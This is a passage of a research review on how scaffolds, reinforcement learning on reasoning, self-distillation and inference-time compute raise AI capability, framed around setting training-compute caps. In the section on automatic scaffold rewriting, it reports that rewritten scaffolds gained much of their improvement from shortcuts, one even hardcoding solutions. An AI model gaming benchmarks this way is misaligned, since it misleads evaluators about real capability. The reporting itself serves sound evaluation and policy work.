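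### Do elaborate scaffolds still help?

In 2023 most models had little or no training in using tools, so scaffolds had to make up for it. Developers now train models on large numbers of agent tasks, and many models can plan, run commands and correct their own mistakes. Several studies from 2026 keep the model fixed and change the scaffold, often called a harness in these papers.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, add special tools for files, long instructions and automatic summaries of earlier work. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Agents don't solve the same problems every time, so Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything.

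No scaffold was consistently best. On the 45 hardest problems, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13 percent of problems in the median case, the same share as running the same scaffold again. Switching models changed 26 percent. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the study, solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier problems it solved more than 90 percent with every scaffold, so there was little room for a better scaffold to help.

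Stripping down a scaffold made little difference to a strong model. Liu and Han separately tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without the file-editing tools, without the command line, and with a version of Claude Code from a year earlier. Each change altered the number of hard problems the model solved by at most one.

Longer tasks give a similar result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's very simple general scaffold as in Claude Code. GPT-5 did no better in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in METR's. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its result. However, the companies designed these products for people who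 check in on the work, and in METR's tests the agents worked alone.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a scaffold's benefit depends on the model. The researchers built a scaffold with removable parts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified with three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from Mistral.

| Model | Full scaffold | Without the planning aid | Command line instead of ready-made tools |
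|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 128B | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% |

The planning aid and the ready-made tools each roughly doubled the smallest model's score, but the largest model did slightly better without them. Without the planning aid, the smallest model often stopped before editing anything. Without the ready-made tools, it often tried to call them anyway, probably because it had learned to use similar ones in training.

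These results also give a rough limit on the gain in compute. With the full scaffold, Nemotron-3 30B still scored 17 points lower than Nemotron-3 120B with only a command line and the planning aid. The ready-made tools therefore helped the smallest model less than a move to the next size, which has four times as many parameters. They did not raise the largest model's score on this test.

Mistral's model is an exception to the trend. It was about as good as the largest Nemotron with the full scaffold, but lost 23 points without the ready-made tools. On another test, mostly of command-line work, it did better without them. A strong model can still depend on a scaffold that suits how it learned to work.

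Managing memory also remains valuable when a task overflows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Fan and colleagues found that with a window of 32,000 tokens, scaffolds that shorten or summarise earlier work scored an average of 36 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than one that does neither. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was under 3 points. In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), which used a window of about 20,000 tokens, better memory management raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. Projects that take days or weeks could overflow much larger windows, so short coding tests may understate this benefit.

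#### Has training absorbed the gain?

This pattern suggests that models now learn in training much of what elaborate scaffolds used to add, but weak and strong models also differ in many other ways. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) offers a closer comparison. It studies systems in which one AI model repeatedly rewrites another's scaffold and keeps the version that scores best. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the score of a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters by 33 points. A Qwen3 coding model of the same size gained only 12.5 points, and its rewritten scaffold did worse than the original on new problems. Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing.

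Fine-tuning may also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower when run in another. Before fine-tuning, the models' scores varied much less between scaffolds.

Some scaffolds improve scores without making the model more capable. Ding and colleagues removed shortcuts from the rewritten scaffolds and gave the original scaffolds as much inference compute as the new ones. In the 21 cases with a clear improvement, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54 percent of the improvement and extra inference compute for 14 percent. For one very small model, the rewritten scaffold was an ordinary program with the solutions written into it. It solved every task in a simulated household without calling the model, so a compute-equivalent gain calculated from that score would be meaningless.

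Other studies find larger effects. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the choice of scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Even in Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 or 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not let the model continue when an answer reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest problems.

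Liu and Han also cite a comparison of five scaffolds whose scores differed by up to 27 points with the same model. But in that study, one scaffold scored 19 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73 percent with a complete one. A broken or badly connected scaffold can hide most of a model's ability, which is a serious problem for evaluators, but this doesn't mean a more elaborate scaffold will improve on one that already works.

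The choice of scaffold often affects token use more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that, with the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

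For strong models on coding tasks, replacing a simple scaffold that works with an elaborate one now seems to raise scores by a few points at most. That excludes the gain from even the simplest scaffold, which lets the model run commands and see the results.

### An attempt to forecast future gains

People who copy or steal a model will be able to use post-training enhancements that did not exist when evaluators tested it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos (2024) tried to estimate how quickly enhancements improve a fixed model. They did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI, and counted only enhancements that use at most 10 percent of the original training compute and multiply inference compute by at most 100.

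One group of researchers started with the gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey, added some others, and adjusted each to what they thought it would be on an average task. WebGPT, for example, had a gain of about 20 on answering questions. They judged question answering relevant to two-fifths of important tasks, so they reduced the gain to 8.

The next problem was overlap. A model that can already search the web gains less from a second search tool. Lifland and colleagues gave each new enhancement an exponent between 0 and 1, where 0 means that it adds nothing and 1 means that it adds its full gain. They put the combined gain from the earlier tools at 9 and gave Toolformer a gain of 7 with an exponent of 0.3, so the new total for tools was

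9 × 7^0.3 ≈ 16

They did the same for prompting, scaffolds, fine-tuning data and methods of choosing among several answers. To combine the five totals, they sorted them from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the last. The exponents were 1, 0.6, 0.6², 0.6³ and 0.6⁴. With their totals for late 2023, this gives

169 × 161^0.6 × 45^0.36 × 44^0.216 × 16^0.13 ≈ 45,000

Multiplying the five totals without allowing for overlap would give about 860 million. The assumptions about overlap therefore matter far more than the exact gain from any one technique. Lifland and colleagues chose the value of 0.6 largely by intuition.

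The plotted total grew by about one order of magnitude per year. Replacing 0.6 with 0.3 reduced the rate to 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, and replacing it with 0.8 raised the rate to 1.6. At these rates, a fixed model's gain over three years could be from about 60-fold to about 60,000-fold.

Lifland and colleagues say the available data are not good enough for a forecast. The "average task" is not well defined, and researchers tend to publish results on tasks where their methods do well. The estimate also does not hold inference compute constant, so part of the trend comes from methods that use more of it. But they probably missed many enhancements, and they guess that the two errors roughly cancel. They also expect diminishing returns. No enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, for example, so the trend cannot continue forever on one model.

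Their table has other problems. LATS multiplies inference compute by about 168, according to a count that its developers confirmed. That exceeds the forecast's limit, yet the table includes LATS, which raises the total for scaffolds from 7 to 44. Adding a technique with an exponent of 0 should leave the total for fine-tuning data unchanged, but the total rises from 30 to 134.

Lifland and colleagues recommended experiments that hold the model fixed and measure its performance directly, without converting the result into compute. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study that did something close to this for one scaffold. It tested 35 consecutive releases of the scaffold with the same model and found no significant improvement in the score, although token use nearly doubled. The study covered only one scaffold over a short period, but it is a reason to doubt that scaffolds will keep adding to a strong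 model's abilities as quickly as they seemed to in 2023.

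## Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can mark makes up much of the training that seems to have made elaborate scaffolds less useful. OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. This kind of training made models much better at maths, science and programming, and at first it took very little extra compute.

### How the training works

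The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known solution or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing out its reasoning and then a final answer. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ. The program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and usually ignores the reasoning. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

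In a widely used algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gets two of its eight attempts correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. If six of the eight were correct, each correct attempt would have an advantage of only about 0.6. The algorithm therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

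If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards on that problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) points out. This is most likely to happen with problems just outside the model's ability.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning needs a lot of text for each piece of feedback. In one set of experiments in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 128 problems per training step, with eight attempts per problem and up to 8,192 tokens per attempt. Each step could therefore require up to 8.4 million tokens, and it produced 1,024 right-or-wrong grades. In pretraining, 8.4 million tokens would have given the model 8.4 million predictions to learn from.

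All of this compute goes into text that the model has generated itself. By the count given earlier, each token takes 10 FLOP per parameter, 2 to generate it and 8 for the comparison and training passes. Generation therefore takes a fifth of the FLOP if the developer trains on every attempt. But the developer has to generate every attempt and can skip training on those the model can't learn from, such as groups in which all attempts failed. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, generation takes half of the FLOP, and if it trains on fewer, more than half. Generation also occupies the chips for longer than its FLOP count suggests, because a model has to generate tokens one after another but can train on a whole finished text at once.

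### How much training compute it is worth

In August 2025 Epoch AI used its fitted curves to estimate the compute-equivalent gain on three tests: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level multiple-choice science questions), MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for a harder maths competition).

In most of its comparisons, Epoch AI paired the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with o1-preview, o1 at medium and high reasoning effort, or o3 at high effort. On GPQA Diamond, o1 at high effort had a gain of about 9. The pairing with o3 is the most speculative, because OpenAI may have built o3 from the later GPT-4.1. Epoch AI also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. Epoch AI could not fit curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok because there were too few models.

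The estimated gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built from. Epoch AI thinks the gain on these tests may be larger than the gain from the Transformer.

Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could estimate how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer thinking. It found a roughly even split. Because the two effects multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

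Even that may overstate the effect of training. With extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With it on, the output grew by a further factor of 10 to 20. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) accounts for the number of tokens and concludes that most of the improvement came from longer thinking. In his example, training modestly improved the model's performance at equal length and also taught it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

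How the gain splits between training and inference affects what a cap on training compute has to allow for. The gain from training is available whenever anyone runs the model, while the rest depends on how much inference compute the user can afford.

The gain also varies between tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. In the wider set of benchmarks Epoch AI tracks, reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10 percent, but raised scores on most of the others by more than 5 percentage points. The exceptions include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative writing.

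One explanation is that a program can easily mark a maths answer but not a short story, and that developers have worked hard on maths. This does not fit every case. On AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 beat GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training but probably took more compute to train. Benchmarks also tend to favour questions with definite answers, so the 10 percent figure probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help with real work.

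Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. They depend on how long each model was allowed to reason, on guesses about which models were built from which, and on only a handful of data points. The test questions may also have been in some models' training data. Epoch AI still considers the estimates fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks.

Later studies have mostly measured how scores rise with more reinforcement learning, or tested whether the training adds new abilities. They have not produced a better estimate of the gain, so the factor of 10 describes reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. Developers have since used far more compute for this training, and the gain for current models could be much larger.

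### From a small share to half of the total

Before reasoning models, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Because post-training's share was so small, they could increase reinforcement learning many times over while adding little to total training compute. The table shows how the added compute changes as the share grows.

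| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in the total from ten times more reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times |

Ord illustrates the step from o1 to o3 with the first two rows, since o3 used about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. The third row is roughly where xAI placed Grok 4 in a chart at its launch in July 2025. Ord estimates that Grok 4's post-training took about 10²⁶ FLOP. In October 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that ratio but were probably close.

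Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning on reasoning could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate it would rise from 1 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in eight months, which is roughly consistent with the ten months between o1 and Grok 4. Epoch AI expected the growth to slow within little more than a year, because each further increase would soon cost nearly as much as increasing the whole training budget. There appear to be no public figures for how developers divided compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning in the leading models of 2026.

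Grok 4's post-training alone used 100 times as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow. If the cap included post-training, a developer could not do reinforcement learning anywhere near the scale of Grok 4's. But the cap would hardly affect the early gains, because the kind of reinforcement learning that produced the first reasoning models took so little compute.

#### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

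OpenAI had trained each new generation of GPT with roughly 100 times more compute than the last. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, was very likely trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If reasoning techniques let a model match its performance with a tenth of the pretraining, that model would cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. OpenAI could then spend more on post-training the smaller model and outperform GPT-4.5.

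OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI suggests that it lacked the time. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments and a large supply of good problems, and experiments on a larger model take longer and use more compute. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding. On this account, OpenAI chose the smaller model because it was quicker to improve. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

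These comparisons cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5. Under a cap on individual training runs, GPT-5 would still count as using less compute, because its final run was smaller.

### Does more of it keep helping?

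Ord argues that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient use of compute, and that scaling it up has seemed to take little compute only because developers started with so little. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on a maths competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent.

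At the slower rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 is roughly consistent with that rate, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Using a rough exchange rate between training and inference, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a million-fold to bring the same improvement as one of these steps. By late 2025, developers had already increased it by about that much while at most doubling their total training compute. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total by a million, which is infeasible. He attributes the inefficiency to scarce feedback, estimating that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information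 per FLOP as pretraining.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too limited for such strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the axes of its charts, and Ord's slopes come from only a few points. The slopes also reflect one company's early methods. OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning compute efficiently while it was such a small part of the total, and better algorithms and better training problems have probably made it more efficient since.

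The gain from additional reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the training method. Epoch AI points to a study in which the scaling curve for an improved recipe was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO. By Ord's figures, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 15 points, compared with 30 for inference. If the slope doubled, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 100 times more reinforcement learning compute instead of 10,000 times more, and a tenfold increase in training would add as many points as a tenfold increase in inference. However, the study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so its curves may not hold for the largest models.

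Epoch AI also says that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference compute, including many of METR's longer tasks. Comparing slopes on a single maths test would not capture this. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the harder tasks usually need long outputs.

If Ord's argument is right, it is mildly reassuring for someone setting a cap, because most of the gains that take little compute have already happened, and further large gains would take too much compute to fit under the cap. But a better training method could produce them without the extra compute, and only a few companies know how efficient their current methods are.

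### Does it create ability or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning needs at least one successful attempt to learn from. Some researchers infer from this that it can only make a model do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Others think it can combine simple skills into abilities that the original model did not have in any practical sense.

Experiments on the question usually measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 measures ordinary performance, while pass@256 or pass@1024 roughly indicates the most the model can do. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, it has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve without enabling it to solve new ones.

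#### Evidence that it draws out existing ability

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

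In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell. The model got better at its usual approaches but lost some of its unusual ones. One base model could already solve nearly every competition problem that its trained version could.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest solvable problems. The base model solved 25 of these hard problems in a set of school maths problems, and gave at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

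Distillation gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning clearly beat its base model, however many attempts the two were allowed, because it had learned from solutions it could not have found itself.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, looked more closely at what the training changes. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in which scrambled symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards or working backwards can solve either kind of problem, but each kind has a method that suits it better.

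Researchers taught some models only one method and others both, then trained them with reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models that knew only the forward method levelled off at about 60 percent, and those that knew only the backward method at about 50 percent. None of these models invented the method it lacked. Models that knew both reached at least 95 percent, mostly by learning which method to use for which problem.

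#### Evidence that it creates new ability

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because it counts right answers reached through faulty reasoning. They counted an answer only if another AI model judged its reasoning correct too. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The result depends on the judge's accuracy, which Wen and colleagues checked by hand. It also fits poorly with the sound reasoning that Yue and colleagues found in base models, although they read only a few dozen cases.

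A cleaner test uses a task for which researchers know everything the model saw in pretraining. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) used functions that alter strings of text. The model learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply two in a row, including pairs it had never seen together, and it could also handle longer chains than any in its training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability.

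In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to shorten strings of symbols by applying simple rules one at a time. They then gave it problems that needed more steps than it had room to write, so it could solve them only by finding shortcuts. Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5 percent overall and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

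The researchers could check every step, so they could see how this happened. The model first became more reliable at the simple rules. Later it began to merge several steps into one valid step and reuse the merged steps on new problems. The researchers reproduced the main result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on problems about simplifying logical circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model found short solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

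#### When each result occurs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems requiring 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percent when the training problems took 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond the pretraining range. The model usually failed on these training problems, but not always. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked much less well.

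Pretraining also had to supply the basic skills. When Zhang and colleagues described the problems in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning failed if that setting made up 0.1 percent or less of the pretraining data. It succeeded at 1 percent, even though those pretraining examples were all of the simplest kind.

Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes from the choice of tasks. Standard maths and coding tests cover material that is common in pretraining data, while the experiments that found new abilities used tasks designed to be new. Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count a better ability to chain steps together as an improvement to an old strategy, while Yuan and colleagues count it as a new skill.

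Experiments by Cai and colleagues suggest that training a model on a teacher's solutions to a few hard problems can help it learn from reinforcement learning when it otherwise would not. Across five models, standard reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues picked 20 hard problems for a model: ten that it could solve only after more than 32 attempts, and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256 attempts. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to these before applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the base model's.

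The main weakness of all this evidence is its small scale. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and some had 100 million or fewer. The training runs were also tiny compared with Grok 4's. Yue and colleagues suggest that much longer training, or tasks in which the model interacts with an environment, might give a different result.

### What the answer means for danger-onset compute

If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has, pretraining limits how dangerous the model can become. An evaluator could estimate that limit by giving the pretrained model hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task and checking whether it ever succeeds. The training compute at which AI becomes dangerous would stop falling once reinforcement learning had made models do reliably everything they could already do occasionally. That point may still be some way off. Yue and colleagues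 found that trained models scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt than their base models did with 256.

Greater reliability could be dangerous in itself. In a hypothetical ten-step task where any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90 percent per step, it succeeds about once in three. The model has gained little in pass@k terms, since it could already do every step. But someone who cannot recognise a correct result, or who can make only one attempt, would find the model useless before the training and very useful after it.

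If reinforcement learning creates new ability, a model's failure in a thousand attempts is much weaker evidence of what it could learn to do. The results with Qwen3-4B are an example on a harmless task. In that case, the danger-onset compute could keep falling as developers gather more problems and better ways to check answers, even if pretraining methods stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that a model cannot jump to a distant ability but may get there in stages, with each round of training bringing slightly harder problems within reach. The researchers recommend that developers retest the model from time to time and choose new problems at the edge of what it can do. An evaluation of the pretrained model would reveal the first stage but not how far the process could go. That would depend on the skills learned in pretraining, the available problems and the compute for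 reinforcement learning.

This uncertainty is a reason to shift some probability in a danger-onset distribution towards lower compute, and to be cautious about using tests on base models to rule out the lower end.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Training in stages could go much further if a model could produce better training examples itself. In iterated distillation and amplification, the developer gives a model extra inference compute so that it gives better answers (amplification), then trains it to produce those answers without the extra compute (distillation). The developer repeats the process with the improved model.

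The best demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, a system from DeepMind that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Ord describes how it worked:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. At the start, its parameters are random.
2. A search program uses the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations, which produces much better moves than the network's first impression.
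3. The system plays 25,000 games against itself in this way.
4. The network trains to predict the moves that the search chose and who won each game.
5. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

Within 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds.

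| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | Low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. The search added more than 2,000 points to the final network's rating. But the network had also learned much of what earlier searches had found, since it played at a professional level even without search.

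For a language model, amplification would mean reasoning at length before each answer, and distillation would mean training the model to give equally good answers with little or no reasoning. If repeating these two steps kept working for many rounds, a model could improve a lot without another pretraining run.

Developers have already done something like a single round. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek built an early version of R1 on its V2.5 model, partly distilled V3 from it, and then used V3 to build the released R1. Ord relays reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. Newer models also need less reasoning for the same result. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December.

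None of this shows that the process can run for hundreds of rounds. GPT-5.2 also benefited from all of OpenAI's other improvements. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning without writing anything down, but does not think reinforcement learning is driving this. When Ord reviewed the idea in October 2025, he knew of no company that had made the full loop work for language models. He warns that distillation might stop helping after a few rounds, need a larger model each time, or work only in fields such as maths and coding.

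Go is also an unusually favourable case because the rules define every legal move, each game has a clear winner, and search reliably finds better moves. A language model, by contrast, can reach a right answer through bad reasoning and then learn that reasoning. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw this when they repeatedly trained their model on its own successful attempts, a simple form of distillation. The model improved quickly at first and then levelled off, because those attempts contained many invalid steps, which it copied. Reinforcement learning did better because it also used failed attempts, making the steps common in them less likely.

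If someone gets the loop to work, a cap that counts only pretraining would not restrain it, but a cap on all training compute would cover it, because the model generates its examples as part of training. Ord expects that each round could take much less time than a new pretraining run, and that a company could run many rounds without outsiders knowing how capable its best model had become.

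## Spending more compute when the model is used

Longer reasoning is one of several ways to get better results from a trained model by running it for longer or more often. Anyone choosing a cap on training compute needs to know how much training compute these methods can replace.

### The main methods

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer. Ten times as much reasoning takes at least ten times the compute. A model can also revise a finished answer several times.

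In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same task many times independently, and the user keeps one answer. A majority vote can choose between short answers, such as numbers, but it does not work for programs or essays, which rarely come out the same twice. Choosing between those requires a checker, or verifier, which could be a set of software tests, a proof-checking program or another AI model.

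Search uses a checker before the answer is complete. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score each step of a maths solution, so that a search could drop weak partial solutions and continue promising ones. This spends less compute on attempts that are likely to fail, but it requires a checker that can judge unfinished work.

Many copies of a model can also work in parallel. With enough chips, a thousand separate attempts can take about as long as one, whereas the steps in a single chain of reasoning have to run one after another. Copies can also divide a large task, with a scaffold to coordinate the work.

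The best method depends on the task. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that none was best in every case. Snell and colleagues found that revisions worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. Hard questions often needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the mixture by difficulty could beat plain repeated sampling while using a quarter of the compute.

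### How success grows with more attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1 percent, the chance is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300.

This formula overestimates the success rate when it is applied to an average over many problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that solved competition maths problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96 percent of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

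Still, the gains can continue over thousands of attempts. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let the same model make 10,000 attempts at each problem. It found the right answer at least once for 82.9 percent of the problems within 100 attempts and for 98.4 percent within 10,000. On a set of real software problems, a DeepSeek model went from solving 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. But eight small Pythia models solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

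### Why the checker matters

These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but the user still has to find the right one. For the programming problems, software tests identified it. For the maths problems, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers). Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the share of correct final choices only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best. For more than half of the problems, the model had produced a right answer but the selection method didn't pick it.

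Iyengar derives a formula that shows why this happens. Suppose that the checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Each attempt is then both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the user picks at random from the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a right one is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

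The second factor approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, so the chance of success can never exceed a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct.

The table applies both formulas to a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time. Both checkers accept every right answer.

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that also accepts 2% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
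| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 34% |

The checker has an error rate of 2 percent, but the model produces 99 wrong answers for every right one, so about two-thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. With a weaker model and the same checker, that share would be even higher.

Weaker models also seem to make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) accepted programs that passed the original tests for a set of programming problems, then used a much more thorough set of tests to see which of those programs worked. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

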